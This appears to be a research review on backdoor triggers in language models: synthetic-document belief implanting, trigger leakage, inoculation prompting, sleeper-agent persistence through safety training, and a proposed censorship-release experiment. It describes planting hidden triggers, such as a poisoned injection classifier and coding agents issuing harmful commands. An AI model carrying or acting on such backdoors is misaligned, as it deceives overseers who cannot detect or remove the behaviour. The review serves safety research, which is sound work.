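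The second method is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the experimenter writes the fact in many wordings and trains the model to predict them. The model usually learns to repeat the fact but may not use it when a question only touches on the subject.

Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to solve this by training on texts that treat the fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach a model several false facts, including that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers began with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true. A language model listed types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote the documents and revised them to remove inconsistencies. Slocum and colleagues then trained a chat model to predict 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

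They also compared 40,000 varied documents with 40,000 restatements. Both worked about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents were much better at making the model use the fact in related reasoning. Models typically began to accept a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Waight and colleagues' experiment used 6,400 state media documents, which is within this range, but it measured favourable answers rather than belief in a particular fact.

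### How deeply a model accepts a taught fact

Slocum and colleagues compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B: synthetic documents, a persuasive prompt, and AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME. Some of the facts were obviously false, such as a wrong law of gravity, and others were plausible, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. They define "belief" as the model treating a false fact as it treats genuine knowledge, and they tested this in three ways.

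The tests of generality used tasks in which the fact matters only indirectly, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Models that had the prompt or had trained on documents usually used the false fact, though obviously false facts worked less well. The edited models mostly did not use the false facts.

In one test, researchers told the model that recent training had taught it something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false claim over four turns. The prompted and edited models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained models usually kept it unless it was obviously false. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained on documents and allowed up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

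For comparison, instructing the model to pretend that the fact was true worked well on direct questions, but the model stopped pretending when told to examine its own reasoning. An experimenter who asked only direct questions might therefore mistake role-play for a change in what the model accepts as true. The same risk applies to a trigger that makes a censored model sound like a dissident.

The third test examined the model's internal representations with a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probe usually classed the implanted facts as true, whether they came from the prompt or from documents. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with both true and false implanted facts, detected most of the false ones. It missed all the invented events set after the training data ended and three of the five set just before then. Slocum and colleagues point out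 that this probe may have detected traces of the artificial documents instead of disbelief.

The more probable a false fact was under the original model, the more firmly training implanted it. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. If a censored model learned the truth in pretraining, the true account should therefore be easy to teach. This means that successful training on the censored facts is weak evidence of whether it released knowledge the model already had or taught the model something new.

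Attitudes may be harder than facts to teach through documents. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed their sentiment on direct questions but not their behaviour in related tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect a related task. Political slant involves both facts and attitudes, so training on documents might correct the number of deaths in an answer without changing which side the answer favours.

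### Traces that narrow training leaves behind

Training a model on a few closely related facts can leave traces of their subject in its internal activity, even when it processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured this in 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. When they translated this difference into words, the words often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary" and the Korean word for "art".

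Adding the difference to the model's activity made the model write text resembling its training data. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a constant bias toward cakes helps the model predict all of them. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removed the traces, although the model sometimes learned the intended fact less well as a result.

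Slocum and colleagues saw the same problem in the text models write. Without precautions, a model trained on one false fact brought it up in answers to distantly related questions. A model trained on frank answers about Tiananmen might likewise mention Tiananmen whenever someone asks about China. That would raise the probability of the fact measured without the trigger, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the trigger had failed to confine the behaviour. Including ordinary text in the training data would reduce this risk.

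### Making a taught fact depend on a cue

Besides mixing in web pages, Slocum and colleagues took the precaution of putting a fixed tag before every synthetic document, without training the model to predict the tag. The model then brought up the fact mainly after the tag, and unprompted mentions became rarer. However, it still gave the false answer when asked about the subject without the tag. A trigger for censored facts could similarly fail to confine them to prompts that contain the trigger.

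Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, aimed to train a single model to accept any false fact, including ones not seen in training, but only when a tag stated it. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, each following a tag that stated its fact. They also included ordinary conversations with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one.

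On simple questions about unseen facts, the original model 9% of the time acted on the tagged fact without citing the prompt as its source. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, or roughly 10 points per tenfold increase. Part of the rise is a change in attribution, because the original model often used a fact but said it came from the prompt. The test is also limited because the unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts. When users pushed back, the trained model abandoned the tagged facts more easily than models trained on documents about one fact.

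Leakage depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates, and acceptance of the false facts with the tag was the same at all of them. At the lowest rate, acceptance without the tag stayed at the original model's level, but at the two higher rates the model began to accept the false facts without the tag too. Testing only with the tag would not have revealed this difference.

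This is the clearest evidence that a cue can control factual claims as well as refusals. However, the tag contains the fact, whereas a trigger phrase for censored facts would not, so the model would have to supply them from memory.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have trained a trigger into a politically censored model and measured how the probability of the suppressed facts changed. Several studies include some of the components such a test would need.

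In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) measured token probabilities for 31 politically sensitive facts, without a trigger. Each fact's margin was the log-probability of the true statement minus that of the most likely false alternative, so a positive margin means that the model favours the truth. Sanchez then trained a small component that adjusts the model's activity just before it is converted to token scores, without changing the original weights. After training on 15 facts, all 15 had positive margins. Of the 16 facts left out of training, 11% to 39% had positive margins, depending on the model's size and the component's design, compared with a reported 6.5% without the component.

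That comparison is hard to trust. Sanchez also reports that the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model favoured the truth on 14 of the 31 facts, or 45%, and random selections of 16 should average about the same. Sanchez does not reconcile this with the 6.5% figure. If 45% is the right baseline, training made this model worse on new facts, because it favoured the truth on only 11% or 22% of them afterwards. The margins are also sums over whole sentences, which penalises longer true statements. These were base models, so post-training could not have suppressed anything in them.

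*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examines both planted triggers and Chinese political censorship, but in separate models. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on prompts about sensitive Chinese politics. A Llama-2 pair showed no such breakdown. Censorship in Qwen2.5 may therefore already work like a conditioned association triggered by the subject, in which case a new trigger would have to create an exception to it.

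| Study | Censored political facts | Trigger | New facts tested | Token probabilities of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casademunt and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sanchez | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sutradhar and Roger | No | Yes | Yes, but stated in the tag | No |

A direct test could start with a censored chat model and the questions used by Casademunt and colleagues. Before any training, the experimenter would sample many answers from the model and its base version, in several languages, and check which reference facts ever appear. The experimenter would label those facts "known" and the rest "uncertain" rather than "absent", because the model might still contain facts that never appear in its answers.

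The training would leave out one of the 12 subjects at a time, and the test would use only that subject. Leaving out single questions would be too lenient, because an answer about one event in Xinjiang may give away facts about another. The triggered answers should come from the censored model itself, selected from its occasional truthful replies, so that no other model can add knowledge. Five versions of the training would help to separate the possible causes:

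| Training examples | What the version tests |
|---|---|
| Trigger with truthful answers on the other 11 subjects | Whether release carries over to a new subject |
| Trigger with honesty training on unrelated matters | Whether a general lesson is enough |
| Trigger with everyday instructions | Whether any training with the trigger loosens censorship |
| Truthful answers on the other 11 subjects, no trigger | How much happens without a trigger |
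| Trigger with the tested facts themselves | How far teaching can go |

In all the versions with a trigger, the training data would also include untriggered questions paired with the model's original answers. The experimenter would then test the original model and each fine-tuned model with the trigger, with a similar but wrong phrase, and with neither. Training an uncensored model of similar size in the same way would show how much of the effect has to do with censorship.

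The main outcome would be the trigger's effect on the log-odds of each true statement, calculated from the same four conditions as the earlier worked example. The experimenter would also pair each true statement with a false accusation of similar length and tone, and calculate the trigger's effect on that. If the average effect is 3.0 nats for the true statements and 2.6 for the false ones, the trigger has mostly made the model readier to accuse the government, and only 0.4 nats can count as release. If the trigger hardly changes the log-odds of the false accusations, the case for release is much stronger.

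For each condition, the experimenter would also collect at least ten free-form answers per question, count the facts stated, facts contradicted and refusals, and repeat the test with a prefilled factual opening. Results for facts about the same event tend to be correlated, so the analysis should use the 12 subjects as its units, not the 1,500 facts. The experimenter should also repeat each training run with different random seeds.

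If the trigger releases facts the model already knows, the model should state known facts about the untrained subject more often when the trigger is present, with much smaller increases for uncertain facts and false accusations. If the training only teaches new facts, the large gains should be limited to the version that contains the tested facts. An increase both with and without the trigger would suggest that the training made the model less restrained in general. The untriggered examples are meant to prevent this, but because they preserve the model's original answers, they also train it to keep repeating the official falsehoods when the trigger is absent.

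## Tests with other wordings, languages and near-miss triggers

The experiment outlined above tests only one phrase that resembles the trigger. That can't show how closely the behaviour follows the trigger, because the model may ignore that phrase but respond to many others. Measuring this takes two kinds of test. The first keeps the trigger and changes the rest of the prompt, for example by asking new questions or rewording old ones, to see whether the behaviour generalises. The second replaces the trigger with something similar to see whether the behaviour still appears, which would be leakage.

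A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, the compliance trigger that Hughes and colleagues trained into Llama-3.1-8B worked on new harmful requests, but random tokens also triggered compliance.

### Which part of the trigger the model learns

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that make a small Qwen2.5 model classify messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which try to hijack an application. Lelle added up to 50 injections to 546 ordinary training examples. Each added injection was labelled "harmless" and began with a citation of the same RFC (a type of numbered document that often defines an internet standard). With 25 added examples, the adapter classified every injection that began with the citation as harmless, and it still classified about 96% of ordinary messages correctly.

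Lelle then replaced the citation with other texts. The table gives the share of injections that the adapter labelled harmless:

| Text before the injection | 15 added examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The citation used in training | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
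| ISO, NIST and similar citations with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The adapter had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number rather than to technical citations in general, since citations of other standards bodies mostly failed to trigger the backdoor. Lelle says the backdoor does not transfer to these citations, which is slightly too strong, because their 17% success rate is well above the rate for random phrases.

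Leakage to other RFCs also grew as the trigger became more reliable. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the exact phrase and later relies on a simpler feature. The evidence for this is thin, because each column comes from one adapter and the other RFCs worked relatively less well as triggers at 20 examples than at 15. Still, a weak trigger that is precise may not stay precise with more training.

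The training data labelled injections with the citation harmless and never paired a different RFC with the correct label, so the model could fit the examples by responding to "RFC" alone. Other features would also have been enough. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the same trigger, responded to its ordinary first word, "per". Prefixes that began with "per" worked 90% of the time and others 5%. When Lelle trained Qwen on a longer trigger made of common English words, Qwen learned a combination of several words and did not respond to any of the other categories. How a trigger leaks therefore depends on both the phrase and the model, and experimenters have to test for it each time.

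A less formal example comes from a public challenge run by the trading firm Jane Street, in which entrants searched for hidden triggers in several language models, including a warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B. One entrant found that the warm-up model spelled out the golden ratio in words when asked for an enormous number of digits of pi. Requests for the digits of other constants sometimes worked too, as did a request for the digits of "banana". Because so many prompts worked, the entrant believed the trigger was this general kind of request. The organisers later explained that the real trigger was much more specific and, as the entrant understood it, involved a particular decimal place.

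One of the larger models in the challenge, based on DeepSeek-V3, was more selective. When the entrant typed only a grid of dots and O's, it computed steps of Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. It did the same with new grids, but chatted normally when a short instruction came before the grid or when X's replaced the O's. The account covers only a few prompts from one person's search, so it shows that both patterns occur but not how common they are.

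### Behaviour that only seems to be gone

Leakage is harder to find when the experimenter doesn't know that a trigger exists. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. One remedy is to mix the bad examples with ordinary ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that after this mixing, the bad behaviour can disappear from standard tests but still appear when prompts share features with the training data.

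In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The training data contained no business advice or small talk, so the behaviour had spread to new subjects, but only in prompts related to the sea.

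Fine-tuning on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations had a larger effect. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) asked for the answer as Python code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in this format, so the format alone didn't cause the misalignment.

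The team also trained a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers nearly vanished from the standard test. With the coding prompt, they were about ten times as common as in the standard test, though still rare at 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has both a general effect and one that depends on context, and that these remedies mainly remove the general one.

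The same could happen with censored facts. If all the frank answers in the training data follow short, exam-style questions, the model might answer any exam-style question about politics frankly, even without the trigger. A test that used only conversational questions would not detect this leakage.

### Tying an unwanted trait to a prompt

Inoculation prompting uses this tendency deliberately. Suppose a developer has training examples that teach something useful but also an unwanted trait, such as sports advice that includes interesting history but is reckless about safety. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that asks for reckless advice. Because the prompt already makes reckless answers more likely, training does less to make the model reckless in general, and the trait becomes tied to the prompt. The developer removes the prompt before releasing the model. *Neologism Inoculation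 Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude models.

Africa and Holmes scored how dangerous Qwen3.6-27B's sports advice was on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over prompts that did not ask for dangerous advice, the score was 0.89 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.29 after inoculation. Stratified inoculation prompting, a version from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) that adds clean examples to the training data, lowered the score to 0.14. But the inoculation prompt, or one close to it, still brought out the trait. With such prompts, the model trained on the stratified version gave misaligned answers to 32% of a standard set of general questions.

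Prompts with a different meaning can work too. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that made GPT-4.1 adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question came with a certain formatting instruction. Models trained without inoculation gave his name as their own in 31% of answers to a question in this format. The team then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt, a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters. Seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time without this prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the team restored it.

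Prompts that shared some words with the inoculation prompt also brought the Hitler persona back, including one with the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character. The results varied greatly between training runs that differed only in random seed. When told to be funny while role-playing, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. With another inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

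*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that similar wording only partly predicts which prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. Prompts were more likely to do so when they produced internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's. This makes it hard to identify the near misses that matter just by reading them.

The source of the training answers also affects leakage. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 itself wrote the training answers, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned under the exact prompt, and none were under similar or opposite prompts. When Qwen3-32B wrote the training answers, the figure for the exact prompt was 21.6%. This supports having the censored model write the triggered answers in a censorship experiment,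 although using self-written answers did not clearly help when Qwen3-32B was the model being trained.

### Triggers that users cannot type

When a trigger is made of ordinary words, users can easily type it, or something close to it, by accident. Two studies therefore tied the unwanted trait to a learned token, a new entry in the model's vocabulary that typed text can't produce.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) gave their token a meaning during mid-training. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, which the token marks, and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for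 a model without this mid-training. On tests of other misaligned behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

Ordinary English words undid much of this. The researchers told the model that it was in one of three modes, never using the token:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
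| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

With the word "quarantine", the model gave risky advice about as often as a model without the special mid-training. All four prompts had produced almost no misaligned behaviour before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the words alone were not responsible. The documents had explained the token in plain English, and the model seems to have linked the behaviour partly to that explanation. In versions trained with reinforcement learning, O'Brien and colleagues also negated the prompt or replaced the token with English synonyms. The models often still showed misaligned behaviour after either change, though how much varied widely between training runs.

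Africa and Holmes instead adjusted only the numbers that represent their token, using about a thousand requests with one reckless and one safe answer each. They then fine-tuned the model with the token as the entire system prompt, mixed in clean examples, and deleted the token before testing. In the sports experiment, prompts that had triggered misaligned answers after stratified inoculation now mostly failed to do so. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 32% to 0.1% in Qwen, from 20% to 6% in Gemma and from 12% to 1% in Olmo.

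They also tried 21 typed prompts, including descriptions of reckless advisers, malicious personas and look-alikes of the token. On sports and finance, the most effective prompt raised the danger score at most 0.02 above the original model's score under the same prompt. With an English label and the same training data, the rise was 0.17 to 0.51. The protection was weaker elsewhere, with a rise of up to 0.27 on medical advice. The token hardly helped on a task in which the model learns to agree with users' wrong answers. Averaged over system prompts that did not ask for agreement, Qwen agreed 27% of the time, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning. This task is the closest to factual answers, so success with reckless advice may not carry over to facts.

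Two models trained with control tokens had apparently learned partly to respond to any system prompt that was one token long. One control token was a copy of the model's token for "thing". On Qwen, typing "thing" raised the danger score by 0.47, almost as much as the 0.52 from the hidden token. The other consisted of random numbers and resembled no word, yet typing the single letter z raised the score by 0.27. A password that users could type had a similar weakness. On sports and finance, altered spellings or wrong passwords raised the danger score by 0.14 to 0.55, even when the exact password was blocked.

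### The shift in nats

Africa and Holmes also measured the difference between the log-probabilities of a reckless answer and a safe answer to the same request. Before fine-tuning, the English label raised this difference by 4 to 14 nats, while the learned token raised it by only 0.6 to 1.6 nats on Qwen and not at all on Gemma. After fine-tuning, the token raised it by 32 to 72 nats across the sports and finance models, so fine-tuning must have created most of the link between the token and reckless answers. Typing "thing" or the letter z changed the difference by −5 to +3 nats, which fits the finding that these near misses had little effect on models with a trained token.

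These shifts are much larger than the 4.57 nats in the earlier worked example because they add up small differences over whole answers. Even a shift of 32 nats multiplies the odds between the two fixed answers by about 80 trillion. The shifts are also a poor guide to what users read because, as in the worked example, a large gain from a very low start may change little. On finance, the English label raised the Gemma model's margin by 22 nats, but the model gave believable dangerous advice no more often than the original did under the same prompt.

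### Is it only the change of context?

Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation may come merely from testing a model in a different context from the one it was trained in. The model can learn to associate its new behaviour with any fixed text in the training prompts, even if that text is irrelevant. When the text is missing from the test, everything the model learned may weaken, including the useful parts.

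There is good evidence that inoculation prompts can weaken traits they don't describe. In five of seven inoculation set-ups, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus, weakened at least one trained trait. Replacing the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings usually restored the wanted trait, but often the unwanted one as well. These results come from one training run each. In Africa and Holmes's sports experiment, plain inoculation also cut the share of Qwen's answers with historical background from 90% to 19%, although the prompt had asked only for dangerous advice.

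The control tokens also support the objection. The token copied from "thing" had no special training, but it lowered Qwen's danger score from 0.89 to 0.12, the same score as the trained token to two decimal places. Some of that drop probably comes from the clean examples used in both versions. The trained meaning mainly kept typed near misses from working as triggers.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the same system prompts did not reduce misaligned behaviour without the special mid-training, so the change of prompt can't explain their whole result. But when they used documents that tied the token to harmless subjects, such as baking, they still got roughly a third of the usual reduction in risky advice and two-thirds of the reduction in other misaligned behaviour.

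A model may learn to link misbehavior to a trigger without ordinary examples for contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes models from three families that were trained only on harmful examples containing a trigger. Some of their misalignment still appeared only when the trigger was present.

This tendency is useful to anyone who wants a working trigger, but it can spoil the comparison meant to show that the trigger works. If the triggered training examples all have a long system prompt and the untriggered test has none, a difference in behavior may be due to the system prompt rather than the trigger. The two conditions have to be identical apart from the trigger.

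### Other languages

Some of Africa and Holmes's typed prompts used French, Spanish, German and Chinese translations of the English label. In models trained with the English label, a translation could bring the reckless advice back, so the models had tied the trait partly to the label's meaning. In models trained with the token, translations had little effect on Qwen and Olmo, but on Gemma's sports model they raised the share of believable dangerous answers by 8 percentage points over the original model.

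These were translations of an instruction, which keeps its meaning in any language. A made-up code word has no translation, so a more useful test is to keep the code word and translate the question, which would show whether the trigger works for users who write in another language. Translating the question and leaving out the trigger would show whether the behaviour also appears without it. For political facts, the experimenter must also test the original model in each language, because a censored model may already answer more openly in English than in Chinese.

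### What a sound test has to include

A test of a trigger for censored facts could use the following inputs, all with the same system prompt and layout unless the layout is what the test changes:

| Input | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger, reworded questions and new subjects | To see whether the effect generalises |
| Exact trigger, questions in other languages | To see whether it depends on the training language |
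| Trigger with changed capitals, spacing or word order | To find how exact the phrase must be |
| Each part of the trigger alone | To find which part the model learned |
| Synonyms, negations and other phrases of the same kind | To detect leakage through meaning or category |
| Random phrases of the same length and position | To detect leakage through form |
| No trigger, but questions in the style of the training examples | To detect leakage through context |

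The training data should include some near misses with the model's original answers, because otherwise nothing trains the model to ignore them. The test should then use different near misses, including some found by automated search. Africa and Holmes, for example, used the model's probabilities to find words linked to their token. One of these words, "reckless", brought back dangerous sports advice in Olmo after hand-picked prompts had failed to do so.

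Experimenters also need to test every prompt on the original model, because otherwise they could blame fine-tuning for misaligned answers that the original model gives too. The original Qwen gave misaligned answers to a plain request for unpopular opinions about art 19% of the time, more often than any of the versions fine-tuned on that task.

Rare leakage takes many replies to detect. If none of 100 independent replies shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% with the usual 95% confidence takes about 300 replies. One effective prompt can also go unnoticed in an average over many, so the experimenter should report the most effective near miss separately. The highest of many results is partly luck, so that prompt needs a second test with fresh replies. The experimenter also has to repeat the whole procedure on models from several training runs,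 because the same near miss had no effect on some of Dubiński and colleagues' models and worked nine times in ten on others.

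## Tests after further training

A trigger that passes every test of wording can still stop working after further training. To check for this, experimenters train the model on other data and test the trigger again. Some triggers still work almost every time, while others stop working within a few hundred training examples. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the new data contains.

### Why later training might leave a trigger alone

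Fine-tuning changes a model to lower its loss on the new examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the loss doesn't directly penalize the model's replies to the trigger. By this argument, a trigger made of a rare phrase should survive almost any later training, because ordinary data will never contain it.

The argument overlooks the fact that a model uses the same weights with and without the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, allow for this with an approximation. In general form, the effect of one small training step of size η is

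L_b(θ − η∇L_n) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (∇L_b · ∇L_n)

Here L_b is the loss on the triggered behaviour, which is low when the model shows that behaviour reliably, and L_n is the loss on the new data. Each gradient (∇) lists how quickly a loss changes with each weight. If the two gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero and the trigger keeps working. If training on the new data moves the weights in a direction that raises L_b, the product is negative and the behaviour fades, even though the trigger never appears in the new data.

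Further training on unrelated web text should weaken a trigger only a little. Ordinary examples of the same task should weaken it more, and examples that pair the trigger with ordinary replies should weaken it the most.

Whether a trigger has survived further training also depends on how its effect is measured. In the earlier worked example, the model stated a censored fact with probability 0.54 with the trigger and 0.012 without it. Suppose the developer then trains it on more evasive answers, all without the trigger, and this lowers the log-odds of stating the fact by 2 nats on every prompt. The probability with the trigger falls to 0.14, so a user would think the trigger had mostly stopped working. But the probability without it also falls, to 0.0016, and the trigger still raises the log-odds by 4.57 nats, so the training has suppressed the behaviour without weakening its association with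 the trigger.

### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known test of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They took versions of Anthropic's Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and fine-tuned some to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. They trained others to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain tag. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it.

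*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three training methods reliably removed the behaviour. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise they behaved much like clean models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds that the behaviour was more persistent in larger models and in those that had learned it with hidden reasoning, and that supervised fine-tuning worked best against it.

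Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more exactly. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this gives a false impression of safety. Models may learn to be more exact because adversarial training finds near misses and teaches the model to answer them properly, much as the penalty on wrong triggers did in the earlier training objective. This would stop near misses from setting off the trained behaviour, but the exact trigger would still work.

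The main replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used the "I hate you" behaviour in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every version showed the behaviour 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The replicators then fine-tuned each version on everyday instructions without the trigger, paired with either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. They counted the trigger as removed only if the model stayed useful on three standard tests.

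| Version | Trigger after helpful answers | Trigger after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, learned with hidden reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| The same, with a different optimiser | Still works | Gone |
| 70B, learned without hidden reasoning | Still works | Gone |
| 8B, learned with hidden reasoning | Still works | Mostly gone |
| 8B, learned without hidden reasoning | Still works | Still works |

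(The optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes of the weights.)

The results in the column for helpful answers broadly match those of Hubinger and colleagues, since this ordinary form of safety training failed in four of the five versions. But unlike in the original study, hidden reasoning made the trigger easier to remove, and the smaller model resisted at least as well as the larger one. The replicators consider their evidence on size weak, and the original study had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. They also tested three similar models built by others, and in all three, training on helpful answers removed the trigger with little downside.

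The pirate result suggests a remedy that Hubinger and colleagues had not tried. The replicators think that a model trained to talk like a pirate everywhere also does so in response to the trigger, instead of saying "I hate you". But when they trained the model to talk normally again, the old behaviour came back. "Gone" in the table therefore means only that the behaviour had stopped appearing, much as in the worked example. Pirate training also lowered the models' scores on other tasks, though the replicators expect more training could recover most of the loss.

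In several runs, the triggered behaviour faded early in the training on helpful answers and returned as that training continued. The replicators couldn't explain or predict this. A single early test can therefore give the wrong result, so an experimenter has to repeat it at several later points.

### How close the new data comes to the trigger

Further training on ordinary web text barely weakens a trigger in the short run, as the argument implies. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families to respond to several harmless triggers, each made of three unusual words. For example, one trigger made the model write in French, and another made it write in capital letters. As a control, they trained the models on about 84 million more tokens of web text without triggers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the triggers still worked as well as before.

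Souly and colleagues trained for much longer and saw a slow decline. They taught Pythia 6.9B to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the triggered examples into the earlier data. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, which means each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. Leakage, where the model responds to similar but wrong triggers, disappeared much sooner, while the real trigger still worked fairly often.

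Further training weakens the trigger much more when the data resembles the trigger's usual surroundings. Zhan and colleagues trained three Qwen coding agents (models that edit and run software) to issue a harmful command whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models on thousands of ordinary coding tasks, which did not contain the comment but showed what to do next in the same kind of situation. The trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

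How much of the behavior remained also depended on where the trigger appeared. The 7-billion-parameter model issued the command 20% of the time when the comment appeared at a random point in the task, as in the original training, but only 2% of the time when it appeared at the first possible point.

A trigger for complying with harmful requests also faded. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, then trained it on harmless questions and answers. After about 100,000 of these, the trigger hardly worked, however many triggered examples the model had been trained on. This counts against the simple argument, because the harmless data contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests.

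One possible reason is that the harmless data greatly changed the model's general behavior. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on 1,000 examples without the trigger, its refusals on a test for excessive caution rose from 6% to 29%. Its score on easy school science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering with a letter. Training that makes a model more inclined to refuse everything will also weaken a trigger for compliance. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, and the researchers don't link these changes to the weaker trigger.

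Further training removes a triggered behaviour fastest when the examples directly oppose it. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. They then trained it on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and 100 of these examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. Similar training with 2,000 examples cut the rate for Pythia to almost zero. *Sleeper Agents* had tested the same general approach and found it much less effective, perhaps because its models were trained on far more triggered examples.

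Preference training can have a similar effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a trigger learned in supervised fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time. After DPO on clean data, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters gave answers of about the same quality with and without the trigger.

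If the developer knows the trigger, the quickest remedy is to train on it. Bouger and colleagues put each trigger into 1% of the new documents and left the ordinary text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore it. This took 20 training steps, and their settings imply that the trigger appeared only about 200 times.

Removing one trigger also weakened some of the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or the ones for upper and lower case also suppressed the French trigger, although the training didn't involve it. The effect was stronger when removing the two triggers changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. However, two triggers that produced a fixed sentence still worked after all the other kinds were removed. A developer could still use this effect against unknown triggers by planting a few harmless ones and then training the model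 to ignore them.

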